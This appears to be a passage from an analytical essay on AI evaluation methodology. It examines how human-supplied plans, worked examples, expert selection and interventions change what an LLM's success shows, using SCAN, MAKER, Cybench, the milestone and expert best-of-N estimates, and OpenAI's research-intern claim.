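If a problem is solved after a decomposer leaks the answer or a person writes a very detailed plan, part of the solving happened before the model began. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the model could do if nobody had split the problem for it, though a company that only wants the work done may not care.

People can help at several points, and each kind of help changes what a success can show.

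| Help from people | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction, such as "devise a plan" | The model can handle problems of this kind when told to plan | Whether it would plan without the instruction |
| Worked examples of similar problems | It can apply a demonstrated method to new cases | Whether it could find the method |
| A plan for this problem | It can carry out the steps | Whether it could write the plan |
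| Intermediate answers | It can do the remaining steps | Whether it could have done the earlier ones |
| Selection among its attempts by someone who knows the answer | It sometimes produces a correct attempt | How often, and whether it can tell which one is correct |

Expert editorials for contest problems and human plans for web agents both belong in the third row, though both also provide some of the help in the fourth. A vote among the model's own answers differs from selection by an expert because it uses no knowledge of the solution.

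There is usually no way to say what percentage of the credit the model deserves. If a model fails without the plan, and the plan is useless without a model to carry it out, removing either one loses the whole success. It makes more sense to ask what the model can do with a given kind of help.

### A command language in 22 examples

Results on SCAN show how much information worked examples can contain. In its hardest version, the test commands need longer sequences of actions than the training commands. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model scored 99.7% on this version with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. Both prompts contained the fourteen translation examples, so the 83.5-point difference comes from the eight splitting examples and from giving the model the pieces in order.

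One of the eight examples splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". It shows how to start from the smallest meaningful command and add one word at a time. The researchers chose the fourteen translation examples to cover the meaning of the whole command language. Together, the two sets are close to a complete manual for SCAN. (A short program also expanded the model's shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 3, into the full list of actions. That was a convenience, because the model could do it with 99.7% accuracy when it had examples.)

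So the result is poor evidence that the model can find a decomposition, but better evidence that it can learn a procedure from very few examples. Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000. The examples don't fully explain the success either, because code-davinci-001, an older model, scored only 60.7% with the same ones. The better model made just 13 mistakes in this test. In six it misread "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it carried out "after" as if it were "and". These are all translation errors, so the splitting seems to have worked.

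To test whether the model could discover the method, researchers would have to give it the fourteen translation examples and ask it to find its own way to split long commands. The chain-of-thought experiment, in which the model scored 16.2%, isn't quite that test, because its prompt doesn't ask for a list of shorter commands.

### A million moves without a mistake

People decided much more in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

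The designers made each step a single move and put the solution strategy in every prompt. The prompt also included the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program discarded replies that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format. It kept requesting replies until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call.

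Suppose each reply is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent, and there is only one wrong reply to compete with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then

chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For short replies, the error rate was roughly one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves would be:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect run |
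|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Without the voting, the run would have been hopeless. The researchers found that small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models. They chose gpt-4.1-mini largely because it was cheap and reliable to run. The success therefore depended more on the design than on any unusual skill in the model.

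But some of what the designers supplied mattered less than it seems to. Models given no strategy for this puzzle most often suggest the same one the designers put in the prompt. The votes also come from the model, and counting them takes no knowledge of the right move. The method only requires each step to be small enough that the right reply is more likely than any wrong one.

Before the run, the researchers used the known solution to measure error rates on a sample of moves, and they used those rates to choose the model and the number of votes. They acknowledge that this may be harder for other problems. They say they supplied the strategy to test execution separately from insight, and they call discovering the best decomposition automatically an open question. So they don't claim that the model split up the puzzle.

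*LEAD* includes a similar method, in which the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the next position. Recording the two separately shows whether the model chose a bad move or chose a good one and then got the new position wrong. A list of moves alone would not show this difference, which helps in deciding what to credit the model with.

### Clever Hans and the person who steers

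In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He was watching his questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when he reached the right number. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that the same thing can happen when a person repeatedly prompts a model to improve its plan. The model guesses, and the person, who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, steers it to a correct plan. Kambhampati gives the person both the credit and the blame, even if they didn't mean to steer the model.

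The steering can be very slight. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, with each guess independent of the others. A person who knows the answer replies "check that again" after every wrong guess and stops after a right one. The model will reach the right answer within ten guesses 89% of the time. The person gives no facts about the problem, but reveals which guess is correct by stopping. A user who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know when to stop, so the guess they ended up with would be right only 20% of the time.

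Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program sends the follow-up prompts, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again. He prefers a program that checks each plan and reports what is wrong with it. This removes unconscious steering by a person, but it can still add knowledge, because a report of which action broke a rule gives the model information about that rule.

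He goes further and doubts that models plan at all. He thinks they piece together answers from their training data. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard planning test about stacking blocks, but its score fell sharply when his group renamed the actions and objects. Ordinary planning programs still work after such changes. This is good evidence about GPT-4, but it predates current reasoning models, so it is a weak guide to what models can do now.

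The Clever Hans argument doesn't depend on those results, and it applies whenever someone who can recognise a correct answer takes part in the run. It is a weak objection to crediting Astra with the conjectures it proved or disproved in Epoch AI's runs, because nobody had a solution to steer the model towards, nobody prompted it along the way, and a computer checked the proofs.

### When a direct attempt understates what a model can do

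One reasonable reply is that it seems unfair to count only what a model does when given a problem without a method. Most people who can do long division learned the method at school, and we still count it as their own ability.

This is a good argument about general instructions and worked examples, but it is less convincing about a plan for one specific problem. Such a plan is more like a long division that a teacher has laid out with blanks for the digits. A pupil who fills in the blanks may know the multiplication tables but not how to divide.

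A model can also fail on a direct attempt at a problem it is able to solve. PlanSearch gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet no information about any particular contest problem, so the model already had the ability to solve the extra problems it solved with PlanSearch.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a philosophical account that helps with such cases. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions.

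They suggest testing this by changing the input. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the question becomes 24 + 34, the model will still answer 57, so it wasn't adding.

Harding and Sharadin treat the wording of a prompt as part of the conditions, like the lighting when an expert inspects a Ming vase. An expert who misses a forgery in bad light may still have the skill to spot it in good light. So they would let each model have the prompt that suits it best, unless that prompt lets it succeed by repeating information it has just received.

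The same test can detect a leaky plan. In the apples example, the leaky plan was to add 2 to 5 to get Anna's 7 apples, then add 5 and 7. If Elsa has 6 apples instead of 5 and the plan stays the same, a model that copies the plan answers 12, but the correct answer is 14. The plan without the leak still fits the new problem, so a model that can do the sums should get 14 from it.

Harding and Sharadin think that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model. MAKER, which completed the million-step run, seems a clear case, because it can solve the puzzle with 20 disks and gpt-4.1-mini by itself almost certainly can't.

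They also distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in the setting where people will use it. If engineers will always write the specification, a test with human-written specifications suits that setting, even though it gives little evidence of whether the model could do without them. Much of the disagreement about staged successes may come from people having different settings in mind.

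Solving a contest problem from an expert's explanation is a different task from solving it without one, and a model can be reliable only when it has the explanation. We can use the account to determine whether the model has either ability, but we still have to specify which one we mean.

### Counting help in bits

Some kinds of help can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking 1 option out of 8 takes three such answers, or 3 bits.

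Suppose a task has five stages. At each stage the model offers eight equally likely options, only one of which leads to a solution. A person who picks the right one every time supplies

5 × log₂(8) = 15 bits

and the chance that the model would have made all five choices correctly without help is

(1/8)^5 = 2^(−15) = 1 in 32,768

The person only chose among options that the model had produced, but those choices guaranteed a success that would otherwise almost never have happened.

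The calculation depends heavily on how many of the options would have worked. If four of the eight were good at each stage, the chance of success without help would be (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, and the same five choices would be worth only 5 bits. The person choosing may never learn how many options were good, because they stop looking once they find one they like.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a related method, *expert best-of-N*, to estimate how likely a model was to complete a dangerous task on its own. At each turn the model writes several possible next messages, and a program ranks them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and takes the first one that seems to make progress. Taking message number *i* costs

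log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

The first message counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as 3.6. If the bits for the whole run add up to b, the estimated chance of success without help is 2^(−b).

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how accurate these estimates are. They used ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete unaided, so they could run each one 100 times and compare the estimate with the real success rate. They tested a second method from the same Google DeepMind work too, the milestone method, which divides the task into stages. These are five of the ten tasks:

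| Task | Real success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Write and use a script for a number sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Find a Fibonacci number and calculate with it | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |

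The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks and bore little relation to the real rates. The doubling task shows why. Almost any message the model writes at any step is fine, so an expert who takes the first one contributes nothing, but the formula still counts at least 1 bit per step. Over eight steps, that gives an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%, for a task that the model nearly always completes.

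Changing the formula wouldn't fully solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug. Each step adds a bit to the total but barely changes the real success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same total as a very hard one, so no formula based only on the total can give the right success rate for both.

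The correct adjustment would compare how likely the model is to write each message with how likely the expert's method is to select it, which is hard to work out. A count of bits is still a useful reminder that an expert who only selects among the model's messages can help as much as one who tells it what to write, but we can interpret the count only if we know how many of the rejected options would also have worked.

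### Stages that make a model look worse

Under the milestone method, researchers test each stage separately, starting the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Then they multiply the stages' success rates. This makes rare successes much easier to study. If a task has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. Ten attempts at each stage would produce one success per stage on average.

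The milestone estimates were much better than the expert ones, but still too low. In the folder task, the agent reached the right final answer in 79% of its runs, but it submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order in only 46%. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the runs that passed every checkpoint in this way, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks.

So stages that someone else chose can hide an ability as well as create the appearance of one. Their designers choose one route, and the model may have others. This is a small piece of evidence that models can find their own route through a task, although these tasks were short and were designed to be done in order.

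*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives an example of how much can depend on the choice of stages. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, two versions of Gemini 1.0 each made ten attempts at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", and both failed all forty. From this, the evaluators put an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one trial. By the same kind of calculation, forty failed attempts at the undivided task would have lowered the limit only to about 9%.

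The lower limit depends on two extra assumptions, that every successful route passes through the four milestones and that the prepared starting points resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cautions that the second may not hold. A stage could be easier if it begins with a person's tidy code instead of the agent's own half-working files, or harder if the agent would have organised the files in a way that suited its next step.

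*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of computer security challenges, accounts for staged help more openly by reporting three scores. In each challenge, the agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The *unguided* score records whether it finds the flag without any subtasks. For the other two scores, the agent is given subtasks, a series of questions ending with one that asks for the flag. The *subtask-guided* score counts only that last question, and the *subtask* score is the share of all the questions it answers correctly.

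The last question has the same goal as the whole challenge, so the unguided and subtask-guided scores are comparable. The difference between them is the gain from the human-written questions. The subtask score is not comparable with either, since an agent could answer four out of five questions and never find the flag.

One of the benchmark's examples also shows how easily a question can give away the answer to an earlier one. The agent has to get past a login that uses one-time passwords. One question asks which file contains the weakness, and GPT-4o got it wrong. The next asks which operator is at fault in google2fa.php, the file GPT-4o had failed to identify. GPT-4o got this one right and went on to find the flag. It scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 4/5 for subtasks, but it found the flag after a question had named the file.

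Later tests don't always keep the three scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 of these challenges and scores only whether an agent submits the right flag, averaged over three runs. This measures complete success, which is probably what matters most to a defender, but it can't show whether a failed agent was one hint away from the flag or couldn't even start.

### Checking what a plan gives away

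Several controls can show how much of a plan's benefit comes from the split and how much from leakage. They work best together, as in this invented example, where the same model tries the same problems under five conditions:

| What the model receives | Success |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% |
| The problem and a plan written for a different problem | 36% |
| The problem and one line naming a suitable method | 48% |
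| The problem and a plan by someone who hasn't seen a solution | 58% |
| The problem and a plan by someone who has | 70% |

The full plan gains 40 points. Any plan, even one for another problem, gains 6, perhaps because the model spends longer on the task. A single line naming the method gains 18, so almost half of the benefit doesn't require a decomposition. A plan written by someone who hasn't seen a solution gains 22 points more than the plan for another problem.

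The last 12 points have two possible explanations. Someone who has seen a solution can split the problem better, but can also reveal more of the answer without meaning to. Researchers could help separate the two by testing hints of several lengths, as Wang and colleagues did for contest problems. If the gain appears only when the hint is long enough to spell out the program, it may come from revealing the answer rather than from splitting the problem better.

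A person who plans without being shown the solution may still find it, because experienced programmers often solve easy contest problems while trying to plan them. Such a plan is fair in the sense that the programmer had no more information than the model, but it can still contain intermediate results, as an oracle plan can. It would help to let plans name subproblems but not give any values. It would also help to replace the person with a model, as Hadhoud and colleagues did when they gave one model's editorials to another.

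Shuffling a plan's steps keeps its facts but removes their order. If the score hardly falls, the model was probably using the plan for its facts, as BLIP-2 seems to have done with Khan and colleagues' scrambled subquestions and answers. But a strong model might put the steps back in the right order, which would be a form of planning. It is therefore best to compare the shuffled-plan score with the model's score on its own plan before drawing a conclusion.

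Giving a model a plausible but wrong plan tests whether it uses the plan at all. If good and bad plans lead to the same score, the model probably isn't using either. If the score drops sharply with a bad plan, the model depends on the plan and doesn't check it for errors. A model that improves with a good plan and recovers from a bad one has a more useful ability, which testing only with a correct plan wouldn't reveal.

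Researchers at Anthropic ran similar checks on models' written reasoning in 2023. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to see whether its final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so a model's written plan may have little to do with how it reaches the answer. When a model writes its own decomposition, a correct answer after a sensible plan is weak evidence of good planning if the model would have given the same answer with half of the plan missing.

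### OpenAI's research intern

In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks.

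OpenAI openly describes much of the human contribution. Setting priorities is part of decomposition at the largest scale, because it means choosing which of many possible questions to pursue. Making a task well defined often involves decomposition too, since someone has to separate the task from the rest of the project and decide what would count as finished. Human interns usually get tasks like this, so "intern" is a fairly apt name. A success is then evidence that the system can handle a piece of research that someone else has defined. The system may still split that piece into steps by itself, which would be a real planning ability over several days of work, but the success doesn't show that it can divide up a research programme.

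The interventions are harder to interpret. If 60 of 100 long tasks succeeded, and more than half of those needed help from a person, then fewer than 30 succeeded without it. How much this weakens the claim depends on what the people did. Restarting a crashed program gives the system almost no information about the research problem. Telling the system that its approach can't work might save it days, and a researcher who picks the most promising of eight directions supplies up to 3 bits of information in one sentence.

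Kambhampati's questions are useful here. People intervened, so the prompting was at least partly manual. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that the system had reached the goal. The most important question is whether the interventions added knowledge about the problem, and a success rate doesn't measure that. OpenAI could get closer to an answer by logging each intervention and what the person knew at the time, then rerunning a sample of the tasks from the point of intervention, replacing the person's reply with one that only says to keep going.
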